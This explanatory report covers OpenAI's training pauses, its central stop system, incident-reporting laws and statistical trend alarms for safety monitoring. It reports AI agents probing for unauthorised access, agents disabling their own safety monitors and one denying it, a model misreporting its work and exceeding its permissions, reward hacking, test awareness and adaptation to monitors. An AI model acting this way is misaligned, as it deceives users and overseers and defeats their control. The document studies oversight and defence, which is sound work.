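| | August | September |
|---|---|---|
| What stopped | Reinforcement learning, or training by reward, on the latest models intended for release | All training, testing and tool use for the most capable models |
| Length | Two weeks | At most 11 days, ending on 1 October |
| Purpose | Strengthen and test the research systems; extend monitoring | Confirm that staff had closed the gap; carry out more security tests |

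The August pause followed both the Hugging Face incident and the decision about Astra. When the pause ended, OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until it had more evidence from smaller runs. It had already stopped work with the research model involved in July.

The 30-minute rule applies only to the activity that set off the alert, so it did not require either of the wider pauses. OpenAI's leaders decided each time what to stop and for how long. They could therefore respond to a problem that affected many runs, but a future warning need not lead to the same response. The September pause had the clearer condition for restarting, since others could in principle check whether staff had closed a particular gap. The condition for the largest run in August, "more evidence of alignment", leaves much more room for judgement.

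The September incident also showed that two weeks of work in August had not been enough. After July, OpenAI had removed many of the connections that models might use to reach the internet but kept some for purposes such as logging. It then had teams of AI agents look for weaknesses. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that the agents found flaws in almost every remaining service. OpenAI fixed the flaws and tightened its network restrictions.

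When training restarted, OpenAI did more than close the gap. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that the company will train its most advanced models without live internet access until better safeguards justify restoring it, though it did not say what those safeguards would be. The company also decided not to resume training the model from the September run, even though the training had correctly penalised what the model did. This was a much broader response to a warning than the July repair, which only closed the route agents had used.

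### A central stop system

On 9 November OpenAI announced Control Room, a system that can stop any research job from getting further output from a model. According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), each job receives an identifier, and the software that runs the models checks with Control Room whether that job may continue. To stop a job, a researcher or a monitoring system sends Control Room an instruction, and the model stops producing output for that job within 35 seconds. The delay comes from temporarily stored permissions, and OpenAI is trying to reduce it to zero.

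This design doesn't depend on the job's own code, which varies between research teams and changes often. If Control Room fails, all requests for model output also fail, so an outage cannot leave jobs running without control. Every research job that uses agents must also have an approved safety case.

CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds start only when a person or an automated monitor gives the instruction. If the reviewer on 20 September had used such a system as soon as they acknowledged the alert, the run would have ended within about 19 minutes of the agent reaching the internet. If they had still been unsure whether to stop it, Control Room would have saved very little time. Control Room would help most if the most serious alerts triggered it automatically and people then decided whether to restart the job. OpenAI has said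 that it eventually wants fully automatic shutdown for severe problems.

An automatic stop makes false alarms more disruptive, because no one can dismiss them before the job ends. CIOL notes that OpenAI has not published how often Control Room has ended a job or how many of those stops followed false alerts. Without these figures, outsiders cannot judge whether the company has set its alarms sensibly, and they may not notice if it gradually loosens them because too many runs are being stopped.

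### What the safeguards cost

OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it checks, although this varies widely between jobs. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the company will not charge customers for it. OpenAI has also said that the work after July brought significant costs and delays to its research, without giving a total. Its head of research, Mia Glaese, told reporters that the company was committed to higher safety standards even when they affected the pace of development, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents*. In November, OpenAI acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that the new requirements slow its releases, and mentioned holding back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

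A company that pauses alone also risks falling behind its competitors. In August, Anthropic said it did not need to slow down. By mid-September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for the whole industry to slow down, partly because of the Hugging Face incident, and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly endorsed the call.

Acting on a weak signal loses little time by comparison. If a needless pause delays one run by two hours, pausing on every serious alert would make up for the lost time if it prevented one two-week stoppage of that run in about every 170 alerts, even without counting the harm to companies such as Hugging Face. The real figure depends on how long runs take to restart and how many are affected, but on 27 June OpenAI would have needed to pause only one test.

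## Trend alarms for safety metrics in AI development

OpenAI's 30-minute rule applies to single serious alerts and is not designed to detect a slow change, such as the rise in probing that the company found in its training records after the July incident. A trend alarm might have detected that rise during training. The main reporting rules for AI developers do not require such an alarm, although the European Union's code comes fairly close.

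### What developers must report

California and New York both require developers of the largest AI models to report "critical safety incidents" to a state office. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* share a definition that covers four kinds of event:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it works, and this results in death or injury.
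- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. "Catastrophic" means that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Tests designed to provoke this behaviour do not count.

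In Europe, developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of that code sets a deadline for each type of "serious incident":

| Rules | Event | First report due within |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days |
| New York, RAISE Act | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| EU code | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
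| EU code | Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| EU code | Death | 10 days |
| EU code | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In New York, the 72 hours start when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has happened. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley.

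Deceiving the developer is the only kind of near miss that the US definition covers. It can count even if nobody is hurt, but the other three events all involve actual harm. If an agent broke out of its sandbox without deceiving anyone or doing any damage, the developer would probably not have to report it in either state.

Neither state requires developers to report a worsening trend. Large developers must send the state a summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. A developer might include a trend if it thought the trend relevant, but the public would not see it, because California exempts these summaries and incident reports from its public-records law. California's yearly report on incidents, due from 2027, will contain only anonymised and aggregated information, according to the text of the law on Counsel Stack.

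The European code mentions near misses but sets no deadline for reporting one on its own. Developers include data on near misses in their follow-up reports on a serious incident, which is too late to prevent that incident. A developer must also update a model's risk report if near misses materially undermine its case that the risk is acceptable. A material change in the model's tendencies can require an update too, so a clear rise in deception could lead to one. This is the closest the three texts come to a trend rule. But the developer judges what is material, and it files the report only for models that it puts on the market, so a trend in a model that never reaches the market could go unreported.

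There are good reasons not to require a report of every near miss. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts near misses as incidents, but notes that no definition of an AI incident had been agreed as of July 2025 and does not suggest that its own definition is ready for use. A reporting duty could also discourage developers from looking hard for near misses, much as the leak limit at Three Mile Island discouraged operators from keeping the results of failed tests. It might work better to require each developer to state which metrics it charts, where it has set the alarms and how often they have sounded.

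Developers probably already have many of the necessary records. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's internal incident plan covers a broad range of incidents, including legally reportable ones, and staff analyse each incident to decide whether the law requires a report.

### Six candidate metrics

An episode, in the table below, is one attempt by a model at one task.

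| Metric | What a worsening would warn of | What OpenAI has published |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking in training, per 10,000 episodes | A model learning to reach its goals by unintended routes | Trends in related behaviour from one training run, after the July incident |
| Attempts at unauthorised access, per 10,000 episodes | A break-in to the developer's systems or someone else's | Individual cases |
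| Deception rate on a fixed test, compared with the previous version | Users and supervisors receiving false accounts of a model's work | That GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than GPT-6 Astra |
| How readable a model's reasoning is to monitors | Monitors missing bad behaviour of every kind | That it measures this during training and before release |
| Share of runs monitored | Incidents that nobody notices | That it monitors all frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations |
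| Time from alert to stop | A response too slow to prevent harm | Times for single incidents; a 35-second maximum for the last step |

These disclosures do not add up to a regular series with fixed definitions, so outsiders cannot chart any of the six.

The rate of reward hacking is probably the earliest warning of the six, because training can strengthen the behaviour long before it causes an incident. It is also the hardest to interpret. Exploiting a faulty grader and searching the network for the answers both count as reward hacking, and the harmless kind may be far more common, so developers should chart each kind separately. A batch with many broken or impossible tasks will also raise the rate, even if the model has not changed.

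Attempts at unauthorised access are closer to a breach. thezvi argues that a developer should treat any such attempt as an incident, even if a safeguard blocks it or the model gives up. This seems right, because a blocked attempt shows the same tendency as a successful one, and there should be many more blocked attempts to count. The public record consists mostly of successes. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* reports that OpenAI found more than 50 instances of its agents posting users' images to photo-sharing sites. Without the number of tasks those agents carried out, nobody can tell whether the rate was rising. A developer would also need to exclude deliberate attacks from the count. OpenAI, for example, has teams of its strongest models constantly trying to break out of its research systems.

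The readability of a model's reasoning affects every metric that relies on a monitor reading it. Suppose a model misbehaves in 4 episodes per 10,000 and the monitor finds half of them, so a chart of detected episodes shows 2 per 10,000. If the misbehaviour doubles to 8 and the monitor now finds only a quarter, the chart still shows 2. OpenAI uses the term "monitorability" for how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. One way to measure it is to insert known examples of bad behaviour into the records and count how many the monitor finds.

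This metric could also give early warning that a model is approaching a limit. OpenAI's framework has three tiers for the risk of losing control of a model, and part of the description of the second is that the model can reliably evade detection, including by monitors that read its reasoning. OpenAI has since proposed that companies agree on capability limits and show that they have adequate safeguards before passing one. It wants the criteria for the first limit to focus on monitorability, because monitoring gets harder as models become more capable. The European code also gives less readable reasoning as an example of what developers should report to regulators.

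The share of runs monitored does not need a trend alarm, because any shortfall from 100% is a reason to act, as the unmonitored tests in July showed. The total number of runs must come from a source other than the monitor, which cannot count jobs it never received. According to Raj, every research job has to request an identifier from OpenAI's central stop system, so that system could provide the total. Business Today reports that OpenAI now also monitors its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent.

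Serious alerts should be too rare to show a trend in the time from alert to stop. Developers could instead run unannounced drills and time each stage separately, since nearly all of the delay in September came after the alert.

### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI has already given up a planned release because safety metrics got worse. On 28 September 2026, the company said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, was less than a month old.

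Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the new model had regressed in two areas. It was more deceptive, in that it did not always tell users honestly what it had and had not done. It was also worse at what OpenAI calls "scope authorization", continuing with tasks without asking permission and sometimes using outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

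The same model was better at finishing difficult tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* reports that it was less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before a task is complete. Jain said it was difficult to balance making an agent persistent with keeping it within its permissions. A single score combining persistence and adherence to permissions could have risen from one version to the next even if adherence got worse, which is a good reason to chart them separately.

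This is the clearest case so far of an AI developer accepting a substantial commercial loss because readings got worse before a release. But it is not quite a pre-committed response. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" but gave no figure for the bar or for either model's score, so it is unclear whether OpenAI acted because the model was worse than its predecessor or because it missed a fixed standard. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, described the decision as part of the normal course of business, since the model would not have been good for users. An agent that misreports its own work is a poor product as well as a safety problem, and a developer might find it harder to hold back a model whose faults its customers would not notice.

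OpenAI also planned to investigate the cause and to train later models from the same base. Reusing the base is sensible if the fault came from the later stages of training, but the investigation needs to establish this first.

OpenAI probably had no duty to report any of this. The deception was directed at users, occurred in internal tests and, as far as the public accounts show, did not involve undermining the company's controls.

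Comparing versions of a model requires many test cases. If deception rises from 2% to 3% of cases, a difference that large would arise by chance about 31% of the time with 500 test cases per version, but only about 0.1% of the time with 5,000. Comparing each model only with the one before it can also hide a gradual rise. If each version's deception rate is 10% higher than the previous version's, no single increase looks alarming, but the rate more than doubles after eight versions. Developers should therefore also compare each new model with one fixed earlier version.

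### A worked example

Suppose a monitor flags 2 in every 10,000 episodes for attempted unauthorised access during a normal training run, and staff count the flags in each batch of 50,000 episodes. The expected count per batch is 10. If episodes are independent, the counts follow a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean, or about 3.2.

The three-sigma line would be at 10 + 3 × 3.16, or about 19.5. But Poisson counts are skewed, so 20 or more flags would occur by chance in 0.35% of batches, more than twice the usual false-alarm rate for a three-sigma line. An alarm set at 21 or more flags would go off by chance in about 0.16% of batches, or one in 630. At one batch a day, that is a false alarm about every 21 months.

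| True flag rate per 10,000 | Expected flags per batch | Chance of an alarm in one batch | Chance of an alarm within three batches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (normal) | 10 | 0.16% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 15 | 8% | 23% |
| 4 | 20 | 44% | 83% |
| 6 | 30 | 96% | Almost 100% |

When the rate doubles, the alarm has a 44% chance of detecting it in any single batch and takes a little over two batches on average. It is much worse at detecting a 50% increase.

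Larger batches detect changes more reliably but take longer to fill. With 200,000 episodes, an alarm set at 61 flags would detect a doubled rate about 99% of the time. With 5,000 episodes, the expected count at the normal rate is one, and an alarm set at five flags would detect a doubled rate about 5% of the time.

The example relies on three assumptions that make the chart look more effective than it would be in practice. The first is that staff know the normal rate. A single batch with 10 flags is compatible with a true average of about 5 to 18 flags per batch, and staff would need at least ten normal batches to narrow that range to roughly 8 to 12.

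Another assumption is that every flag is correct. If half of the usual 10 flags are the monitor's mistakes, doubling the real behaviour raises the expected count only to 15, and the chance of an alarm in one batch is 8% instead of 44%.

Episodes may also not be independent. A model often attempts the same task many times, and in July OpenAI's agents passed discoveries to one another, so flags can come in clusters. If clustering doubles the variance of the counts, about 2.1% of batches (one in 47) would raise a false alarm under one standard statistical model, the negative binomial. Counting how many different tasks were flagged, instead of counting every flag, would reduce this problem.

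### Deciding the response in advance

The table below is one possible set of responses for this example. The times are illustrative and assume one batch a day.

| Signal | Response | Owner | Deadline | Condition for carrying on or restarting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 or more flags in a batch | Read every flagged episode and check the monitor; training continues | Safety researcher on call | 4 hours | A written cause that a second researcher has checked |
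| No cause found by the deadline, or another alarm within three batches | Pause the run and save the model | Head of safety | 30 minutes | Staff have fixed the cause, and a trial batch has 12 flags or fewer |
| An agent crosses a security boundary | Stop the job automatically | Central stop system; security lead on call if the job is still running | 1 minute; 5 minutes for the security lead | Someone outside the research team confirms that the gap is closed |
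| A job runs without monitoring, or the monitor finds fewer than 90% of known cases | Pause the affected jobs | Head of monitoring | 30 minutes | Full coverage, and at least 90% of known cases found |

The first alarm leads only to a check, because a small rise may not matter. A second alarm within three batches is much stronger evidence that the rate has risen. It would follow the first only 0.5% of the time if the rate had not changed, compared with 83% if it had doubled.

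For the same reason, the trial batch before a restart has a fixed pass mark of 12 flags or fewer. The batch will pass 79% of the time if the flag rate is back to normal, but only 4% of the time if it is still double the normal rate. Staff should run the trial from a version saved before the rise, with the fix in place. If the trial fails, they should count the next batch together with the failed one, so that they cannot keep repeating the trial until it passes.

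No one should approve the restart of their own project. The European Commission's code presumes that a developer has allocated responsibility properly if, among other things, the executive who monitors risk management does not also run research or product development. OpenAI's guidelines for training, as thezvi summarises them, call for approval from the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist. thezvi would add the board and members of the technical staff. Requiring more approvers makes a hasty restart less likely, but one person should be able to order a pause.

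### Where the comparison with industry breaks down

AI developers replace their models every few months and update their monitors in between, whereas a refinery's tower stays much the same from year to year. Each replacement or update can make the old baseline useless. Training is also supposed to change the model, so even a single run lacks the long stable period that control charts require.

Fixed reference tests solve part of this problem. The developer keeps a set of recorded episodes and runs every new monitor on them alongside the old one. Suppose the old monitor flags 2 per 10,000 of these episodes and the new one flags 3. The change of monitor alone raises the expected count per batch from 10 to 15, so the developer has to raise the alarm threshold from 21 to 28 flags to keep a similar false-alarm rate. Leaving it at 21 would cause a false alarm in about one batch in 12. Staff can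 compare a new model's flag rate with those of earlier models on the same tasks at the same stage of training. Developers can also save a model, return to an earlier version and run the same batch again, which operators of mines and reactors cannot do.

Training against a monitor is a more serious difficulty, because a model can adapt to the monitor, whereas a leaking pipe does not adapt to a gauge. If a model loses reward whenever the monitor flags it, it may learn to avoid the behaviour or just to avoid the flag, and the number of flags on the chart falls in both cases.

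The best available response is to keep at least one detector out of training and use it only for measurement. OpenAI's guidelines include a related rule against training on the model's written reasoning. This separation is hard to maintain, because staff who repeatedly choose the training method that scores best on the separate detector are also training against it, though more slowly. An alarm for unexplained falls in the number of flags would help. In the example above, a batch with 2 flags or fewer would occur by chance only about 0.3% of the time, so staff should check the monitor before counting such a batch as progress.

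Models may also recognise when they are being tested and behave better than usual, so a newer model could look safer than its predecessor only because it is better at spotting tests. GPT-6.1 Astra scored worse despite any such effect, so its regression is more believable, but a future improvement would deserve more suspicion. Developers can compare the rate in tests with the rate in similar real work inside the company, and treat a widening gap as a separate alarm. OpenAI's guidelines also call for tracking how often models seem aware of a test.

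A developer also cannot assume that the monitor stays on. In October, two of OpenAI's agents disabled or weakened monitoring during internal coding jobs, and one denied it, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*. Missing data should therefore set off an alarm as reliably as a bad reading does, and agents should not be able to change the system that checks for it.

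Capability can jump between measurements, which can make a steady rate of bad behaviour more dangerous. Suppose a model makes 10 attempts at unauthorised access per batch and 1% succeed, an average of one success every ten batches. If the next version is much better at hacking and 20% succeed, the average rises to two successes per batch, but the alarm does not go off because the number of attempts has not changed. Developers should therefore lower the alarm levels whenever capability rises, and measure capability more often.

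Under the European code, developers are to run lighter tests at set points during development, defined for example by time or by the computing used in training. They must also keep a safety margin that allows for improvements after the last assessment. OpenAI favours basing capability limits on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, in combination with other tests. Developers can calculate perplexity frequently during the first stage of training. But the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that it is difficult to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable in later training with little change in perplexity.

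All of these remedies depend on the developer's honesty, since the developer chooses the metrics, runs the monitors and decides when to reset a baseline. An outside auditor could keep some of the reference tests secret, compare the list of all jobs with the list of monitored ones, and review every change to a threshold. The European code already calls for developers to give independent evaluators access to their most capable released models, including the models' reasoning where available. Auditing a training alarm would require earlier access, during the training run. The auditor could then insert a series of known bad episodes without warning and time how long someone takes to pause the run.
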